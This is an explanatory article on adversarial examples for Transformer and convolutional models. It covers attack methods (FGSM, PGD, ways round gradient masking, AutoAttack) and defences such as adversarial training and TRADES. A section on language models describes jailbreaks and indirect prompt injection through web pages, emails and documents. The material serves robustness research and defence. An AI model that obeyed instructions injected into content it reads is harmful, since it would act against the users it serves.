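# Adversarial examples and the limits of adversarial training in Transformer models

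## What adversarial examples are and what a Transformer does with its input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. In the textbook case, an attacker alters the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier labels it as something else. Researchers have found such inputs for image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. The main defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial inputs generated against it during training. This makes models harder to fool, but attackers can still break them. The same is true of Transformers, the family of neural networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers.

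### Goal, knowledge and permitted change

The definition is vague until someone states the limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call that statement a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, they argue, nobody can properly test whether a defence works, because an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture or tamper with the model itself.

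An attack on a classifier can be untargeted or targeted, depending on the attacker's goal. Let C(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to an input x, and let y be the correct class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ with C(x′) ≠ y, so any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for an x′ with C(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a particular wrong class. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives both definitions in this form. Often only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware author gains when a detector classifies a malicious program as harmless, but not when it classifies a harmless program as malicious.

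Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each input value would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes grey-box attacks as falling in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, yet researchers usually test defences against white-box ones. Carlini and colleagues justify this with reasoning from cryptography: a defence should not depend on its workings staying secret, and one that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one.

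For images, an attacker's change δ must usually satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value and ε is the perturbation budget. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are usually written as fractions of 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses an ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An attacker on ImageNet may therefore raise or lower every pixel value by up to four steps, about 1.6% of the range. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack.

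Different norms permit different changes. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and RobustBench allows 0.5 of it on CIFAR-10. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, as the L∞ rule allows, gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times that limit. But the L2 rule would let an attacker move one value by half its range, which the L∞ rule forbids. Because of differences like these, success rates under different threat models are not comparable, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns.

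Researchers chose the usual budgets in earlier work so that an altered image should keep its true label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors caught nearly all of the altered images. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm limits match real threats poorly, but hold that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. The disagreement is about what a realistic attacker can do. An attacker who has to get past a detector has less freedom than the L∞ rule allows, while one who can rotate the picture or put a sticker on a road sign has more.

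### The discovery

Work on evading learned classifiers goes back to at least 2004, when the targets were systems such as spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) set off the present field by showing that a deep image classifier which recognises an object well can give a different answer for an almost identical picture, contrary to the natural assumption. The paper named such inputs adversarial examples.

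To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l and searched for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, which minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label l (its error measured as if l were the right answer). Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on the correct label, whereas this search kept the weights fixed and changed the image.

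The search succeeded on every network and every sample they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every picture in a randomly chosen, barely altered set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

Two further results made this hard to dismiss as a quirk. First, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but 0% of the time under adversarial changes with around one-sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation. Second, adversarial images built for one network also fooled networks with different designs, and even networks trained on entirely separate data. The success rate ranged from 2% to 87% among the MNIST models, but this transfer lets a black-box attacker build an attack on their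 own model and then try it on someone else's.

### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. Adding a change η to the input gives

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

so the score moves by w·η. Under an L∞ budget the attacker does best to push every input value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign: up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative. All the contributions then add. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by ε·m·n. The budget does not grow with the number of inputs, but the shift does.

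A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 4/255, the worst-case shift is 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, about 23.6. This ignores pixels already at black or white, which can move only one way. If the shift applies to one class's score in a softmax classifier and the other scores stay fixed, it multiplies the odds of that class against any other by more than ten billion.

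Random noise that changes each value by the same amount has a much smaller effect, because its signs are random and the contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.06, nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift. This is why a network can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a tiny adversarial change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave nearly linearly because designers choose components that are easy to train. If so, an attacker can treat the loss as linear around the image and take one step, η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ), where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, far larger than the values used today, this "fast gradient sign method" raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87%. On ImageNet, a change of 0.007 per value was enough to change the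 label that GoogLeNet, another strong classifier of the time, gave a photograph.

The method's success is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the line from an image to its adversarial version, and found more bending in that direction than in random ones. The two images also fell in different linear regions of the network, which contradicts the assumption behind the argument. The arithmetic still proves that many inputs and a linear score are enough to make a model vulnerable. But the explanation is incomplete for deep networks, and there are competing ones, including the view that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice.

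### From input to output in a Transformer

A Transformer works on a sequence of vectors. For text, software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images with as few changes as possible. Its Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches yields 196 tokens. Each patch holds 768 numbers, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get the patch's embedding. The model also adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

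For an image, this first step is exactly the linear case. Each entry of a patch embedding is a weighted sum of 768 pixel values, so if the weights have an average size of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can change an entry by at most 0.12. The layers above determine what happens to that small shift.

Each of those layers performs two operations. Self-attention first computes how strongly each vector matches the vectors at other positions, turns those matches into weights that sum to one for each vector, and takes a weighted average of information from those positions. A small ordinary network, called an MLP, then processes each position separately. Each operation adds its result to the existing vector, so earlier layers' results are carried forward. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 such layers and 86 million parameters.

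After its last layer, a ViT computes one score per class from the class token's vector. A language model that generates text computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the vector at the last position. It converts these scores to probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

Convolutional networks are the older design for images, and researchers first studied adversarial examples closely in them. They apply the same small learned filters across the whole picture. Each filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels, so information from opposite corners meets only after many layers. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) notes that in a ViT every position has access to the whole image after one self-attention block. A change to one patch can therefore affect every other patch's vector almost at once. A ViT also starts with almost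 no built-in knowledge that neighbouring patches belong together and has to learn it. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, the ViTs of Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, but they matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images. These differences do not settle which design is easier to fool.

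### Why language is a different case

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't slightly change a token such as "film", because tokens are discrete. The gradient still gives a direction for moving the token's embedding, but usually no real token has the resulting embedding, so the attacker has to try substitutions. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as extremely inefficient and close to random. It adds that human experts often produce the strongest attacks on language models, whereas automated search consistently beat people at attacking image classifiers.

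There is also no agreed measure of a small change. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never indistinguishable. In one review, changing "film" to "films" flipped the classification by BERT, an early Transformer for text, from negative to positive. Almost any reader would accept that as the same review, but other edits are harder to judge. The researchers list four requirements that an altered text might have to meet: keeping the original's meaning, staying grammatical, keeping most of the original's characters, or arousing no suspicion.

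A model appears less vulnerable when these conditions are enforced more strictly. Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks that swap words for synonyms. Human judges rated whether the altered texts kept their meaning on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "agree", and the averages for the two attacks were 3.28 and 2.70. When the team tightened one attack's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, in large part because the earlier figure had counted edits that changed what the text said.

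With general-purpose language models, the failure is often that an attacker gets the model to produce material its developer wants it never to produce. Image attacks need a limit on how much the input changes, because if the attacker turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A forbidden answer is a failure whatever the input was, so researchers almost always let attackers write anything and limit their effort instead. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists limits on the attacker's number of queries, computing power and time. Some researchers think these models are easier to defend, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs regardless of context. Rando and colleagues doubt this, because "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

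Most such attacks are called jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. Prompt injection, in the sense that matters most for AI agents, means hiding hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. The attacker is a third party, and the user may be the victim. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "direct prompt injection" for instructions that the user types in to override those of the application's designer.

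Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. Database software once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into fields meant for data. Programmers learned to fix it by sending commands and data separately, but a language model does not allow this separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, therefore treats the attack as a risk that no product can fully remove and that grows with the tools the model can use.

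## How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, an attack alters the training images before each update of the network's weights, and the network learns to give the altered images their original labels. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made this computationally practical with their fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On MNIST digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.25, adversarial training cut their network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another. But they tested the network only with the one-step attack it had trained on, and a network trained this way can fail completely against a stronger attack.

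### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss J(θ, x, y) over images x with labels y. They replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

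min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging permitted change δ, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even this worst loss low. If a network brought the objective close to zero, practically no permitted change would fool it, however the attacker searched for one. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack that approximates it.

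One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, typically 128 or more.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the inner attack, which changes each image within the budget so as to raise its loss.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss.

The next batch then faces an attack on the new weights, so the adversarial images keep up with the network as it changes.

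The update in step 3 ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which δ does the most damage. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, a small step that lowers the loss at the worst-case input still lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss isn't smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore also ran experiments and found that the loss on adversarial training images fell steadily.

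### The inner attack: FGSM and PGD

FGSM takes the single step described earlier:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Where the loss curves, the gradient at x can be a poor guide to what happens a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁰ = x + random noise between −ε and ε

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α sets how far each pixel value moves per step. The projection Π pulls any value more than ε from its original back to that limit and keeps all values within the valid pixel range.

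For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, using seven steps of size 2. Suppose the random start puts one value 5 above its original and the gradient stays positive. The first step takes the value to 7 above the original. The second would take it to 9 above, so the projection returns it to 8, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Seven steps can move a value by 14, and the permitted range is 16 wide, so the attack can get almost anywhere in the range from any start. With much smaller steps, it would run out of steps before it could cross much of the range, and with much larger ones, it would jump from one edge to the other.

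Because of the random start, the network trains on a different altered version of an image each time the image is used. The team also used random starts to check the attack, running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and comparing the final losses. The end points were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The team therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence covers only a few images and doesn't rule out rare, much worse inputs that PGD would miss.

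In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2018), a wide convolutional network trained against PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. Madry et al. attribute this to the more complicated decision boundary a robust classifier needs, since it must put the whole box of permitted changes around each image on the correct side, not just the image itself.

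### An exact solution for a linear classifier

For a logistic classifier, the inner attack has an exact solution, and the effect on the weights is easy to see. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, with no constant term. The margin y·w·x is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y·w·x)).

As in the linear argument above, the attacker does best to move every input value by the full ε, here with δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

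log(1 + exp(−(y·w·x − ε‖w‖₁)))

With w = (2, −1), x = (0.3, 0.2), y = +1 and ε = 0.2, the original margin is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the classifier labels x correctly. The weights have an absolute sum of 3, so the attack lowers the margin by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, to −0.2. The classifier mislabels the altered input, (0.1, 0.4), and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.80. FGSM finds this input in one step because the gradient's direction is the same everywhere. On real data, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

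In the small example, training on the worst-case loss adjusts w to increase the margin under attack. Raising the first weight by one unit adds 0.3 to the original margin and 0.2 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.1. Moving the second weight from −1 to 0 adds 0.2 to the original margin and lowers the penalty by 0.2, for a net gain of 0.4. Raising it past zero adds 0.2 per unit to both the original margin and the penalty, so there is no further net gain. At w = (2, 0), the margin is 0.6 without an attack and 0.2 with one, so the classifier is right in both cases.

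The difference appears after a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1. Ordinary training moves the weights to (2.120, −0.920), and the sum of their absolute values grows from 3 to 3.040. Adversarial training moves them to (2.055, −0.780), and the sum shrinks from 3 to 2.835.

Adversarial training keeps a weight at zero unless its input's average association with the label across the dataset is stronger than ε. This average counts examples with small or negative margins most heavily. Ordinary training would also use many weaker inputs, because each adds a little accuracy, but an attacker can combine their small contributions to shift the score by a large amount.

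The penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but here the penalty is inside the logarithm. Its pull on the weights is 0.55ε when the worst-case margin is −0.2, and only about 0.007ε when that margin is 5. It therefore fades once the classifier is correct by a wide margin, whereas weight decay continues at full strength. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but with an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, the network's error on its own training data remained above 5%. If a classifier never reaches wide margins, though, the adversarial penalty doesn't fade, and it worsens underfitting.

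### TRADES and the price in accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. Natural error counts the images that it gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error counts those that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a loss with one term for each:

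J(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and x′ is x after any permitted change. The KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are identical. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ and allowed the two lists in either order. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses the form with β given here.

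In a two-class example where the first class is correct, suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original image and 0.6 and 0.4 for the altered one. It picks the right class both times. The first term of the loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With β = 5, the second term is 1.56, so training adjusts the weights almost entirely to make the two outputs agree.

The inner attack instead searches for the x′ whose output differs most from the output for x. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes finding this x′ with a few PGD steps on the divergence. The attack has to start from a slightly perturbed image, because at x itself the divergence is zero and its gradient gives no direction. The second term doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also train on unlabelled images.

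Raising β makes the model more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. At β = 0.1, they measured 91.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 26.5% under attack. At β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%.

They also constructed an example in which accuracy and robustness must conflict. Points lie on a line where the correct label alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker can always move a point into a neighbouring segment, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example proves the conflict only for data whose true label changes within the attack budget. Researchers choose budgets for images that should be too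 small to change the true label, so some of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 may come from limited data and imperfect training.

### The cost of the attack steps

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. An update with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as one in ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings that fit this closely. On one graphics card, an epoch (one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set) took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, 25 seconds with FGSM, and 13 seconds with "free" adversarial training, a ratio of almost exactly 8 to 2 to 1. Free adversarial training, an earlier shortcut by Shafahi and colleagues, takes the gradients for the image and the weights from the same backward pass.

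Training time depends as much on the number of epochs as on the length of each. The original seven-step recipe took about 83 hours on this hardware. Wong and colleagues used techniques from speed competitions, namely lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. They reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes with seven-step PGD, and needed six minutes with FGSM.

### Catastrophic overfitting

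The faster one-step version of adversarial training can collapse without warning, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) plotted a typical case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tracked its test accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. Just before the collapse, accuracy was 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped to 0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had become more robust.

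The collapse happens because FGSM works only while the loss is close to linear around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget, which is 1 for a perfectly linear loss. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. One-step training lowers the loss only at the point FGSM picks for each image. The network can do this either by becoming robust or by making the loss so nonlinear that FGSM picks a harmless point. In a tiny network with four filters, the researchers traced the nonlinearity to one filter, an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the nonlinearity in deep networks.

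Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point to fix the problem. In their tests, this raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%. A step of 10/255 raised it further to 46%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0%. They suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to changes of every size within the budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by forcing PGD to use only full-size changes during training. Robustness was 50.6%, about the same as the 50.5% for normal PGD. They argue that a random start helps only because it makes the average change smaller, which keeps it where the loss is still nearly linear. When they stopped training early, FGSM with no randomness and a smaller step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, close to the 45.6% with a random start. Their explanation has the better support because each of these experiments changed the one factor in dispute.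 *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) adds that a network can recover after it collapses. FGSM training without random starts still ended with a robust network as long as a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

A random start only postpones the failure. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. With perturbations of up to 10/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 0% robust accuracy even with a random start. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point point in different directions. It prevented the collapse even over 200 epochs, but it made FGSM training three times slower, which removes much of its speed advantage over PGD. A precaution that takes less computation is to run a short PGD attack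 on one training batch after each epoch and stop training when accuracy drops sharply.

### Robust overfitting

Training with a strong inner attack has a problem that develops more slowly. Long training rarely hurts performance on new images in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robustness on the training images kept improving. Accuracy on unaltered test images, the usual measure, rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period and so did not show the loss of robustness.

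The same pattern, robust overfitting, appeared on every dataset tested. Robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.3% to an average of 14.5% on ImageNet, where the results fluctuated widely. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting isn't caused by a weak inner attack. The network remains robust to the training attack on its training images, but this robustness carries over less and less to new images, so testing on the training data can't detect the problem.

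The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the network from the epoch with the highest score. For a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the epoch on the test set. Standard methods such as weight decay, blanking out parts of images or blending pairs of images did no better on their own than stopping early.

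This changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress, because much of TRADES's apparent advantage over plain PGD training had come from when training stopped. TRADES had seemed to win by more than nine points on CIFAR-10, 56.6% to 47.0%. When researchers selected the best epoch for both methods, plain PGD training reached 57.7% in the same test.

The cause of the decline is less clear. Rice and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust but still overfitted, so excess size alone does not explain it. Other researchers have linked it to the network's estimates of how typical natural and adversarial inputs are. Training on more images clearly improved on early stopping.

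### Extra and generated images

Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and their best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network that sees each of them hundreds of times can learn to resist attacks on those particular images. With more images, it has to learn features that remain robust more generally.

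Suitable extra photographs aren't always available, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained TRADES networks on images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. For their smallest collection, they generated five million images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier scored highest for their class. For larger collections, they kept every image and filled each batch with 20% original and 80% generated images.

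Wang and colleagues kept each epoch at 50,000 images despite the additional data. Their largest run lasted 2,000 epochs and drew about 80 million samples from a pool of 50 million generated images. The network therefore trained on each generated image fewer than twice on average, which left little chance to memorise it. They report that the generated data eliminated robust overfitting.

They measured robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 with AutoAttack, the standard test, which is a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, their largest convolutional network reached 65.5% with one million generated images, 67.9% with five million and 70.7% with 50 million. The best earlier results for this design were 57.1% without generated images or outside photographs and 66.6% with outside photographs. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 42.7% with 50 million generated images, compared with earlier results of 30.0%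 without generated images or outside photographs and 36.9% with outside photographs.

Wang and colleagues credited the quality of the images. With a medium-sized network, one million of their images gave 63.35%, almost the same as the 63.38% that an earlier team got with 100 million images from an older diffusion model. But the comparison doesn't isolate image quality, because the labelling also differed. Wang and colleagues' diffusion model generated each image for a chosen class, which served as its label, while the earlier team had to label images afterwards.

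Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that image quality is the main factor. They point out that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and that networks trained on generated images need fewer independent directions in their internal vectors to classify well (11 rather than 14 in one comparison).

Their own method takes more from the diffusion model than its pictures. To remove noise from an image, a diffusion model has to represent what the image contains, and these internal vectors turn out to be fairly insensitive to small adversarial changes. During adversarial training, Huang and colleagues feed the adversarial image to the classifier and a slightly noisy version of the original to a frozen diffusion model. A small additional network translates the classifier's internal vector into the diffusion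 model's format. The training loss then becomes

adversarial training loss − 1.2 × cosine similarity of the two vectors

so the classifier learns to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. After training, the classifier works without the diffusion model and runs as fast as before. The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, in per cent, were as follows. The WRN networks are convolutional, and ViT-B/2 is a Vision Transformer, whose training recipes raise questions of their own.

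| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without → with alignment | Robust accuracy, without → with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 84.6 → 89.2 | 55.3 → 57.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1 → 92.3 | 63.4 → 64.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4 → 93.2 | 67.3 → 67.9 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4 → 95.1 | 71.3 → 72.0 |

Alignment helped in every row of the table, but it added less than a point of robust accuracy when the network also trained on generated images. On CIFAR-100 with one million generated images, it raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 35.7% to 36.3%. The number of generated images matters much more than alignment, and even the best network in the table loses 23 points of accuracy under attack.

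The benefit seems to come from learning to generate images, not just from training on noisy ones. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with one million generated images fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the result with no alignment.

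## How robustness is measured

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly whatever an attacker does within the budget. Nobody can compute this by trying every change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and under a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so one image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible versions. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

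Researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and further attacks can lower it but not raise it.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the label. Such proofs often give figures far below the true value, but they can come close for networks trained with them in mind. The CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench includes one such network, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. But the network labels only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly.

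### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on images follow the gradient, so a classifier can appear robust only because its gradient is useless to the attacker. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial images still exist, but the attack can't find them. Catastrophic overfitting is an accidental form of gradient masking.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They found three causes and a way around each:

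- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. The attacker runs this step normally when computing the output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns nearly the same image that it received, the attacker can simply treat it as doing nothing.
- Other defences change the image at random before classifying it, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
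- Some defences process the image in a long loop, through which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, reducing the accuracy of four to 0%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

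Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a gradient attack is not working properly. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Others are that a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, or that random guessing finds adversarial images the gradient attack missed. An attack that works properly should also reach 100% success when the size of the perturbation is unlimited.

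### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail because of how researchers set it up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common causes, a fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. If a two-class classifier's output for the correct class is 5 higher than for the wrong one, the gradient of this loss is small but usable. Multiplying both outputs by 100 changes no decision, but it lowers the wrong class's probability to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero too, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the input.

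Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it for each defence:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy loss.** This version of PGD takes 100 steps and adjusts their size itself. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.
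2. **APGD with a loss that ignores scale.** The attack lowers the gap between the correct class's output and the highest wrong one, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest outputs. Outputs of 6, 4 and 1 give (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4, and so do 600, 400 and 100. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB.** This attack also uses gradients and tries nine target classes, but it looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It succeeds if that change fits the budget.
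4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

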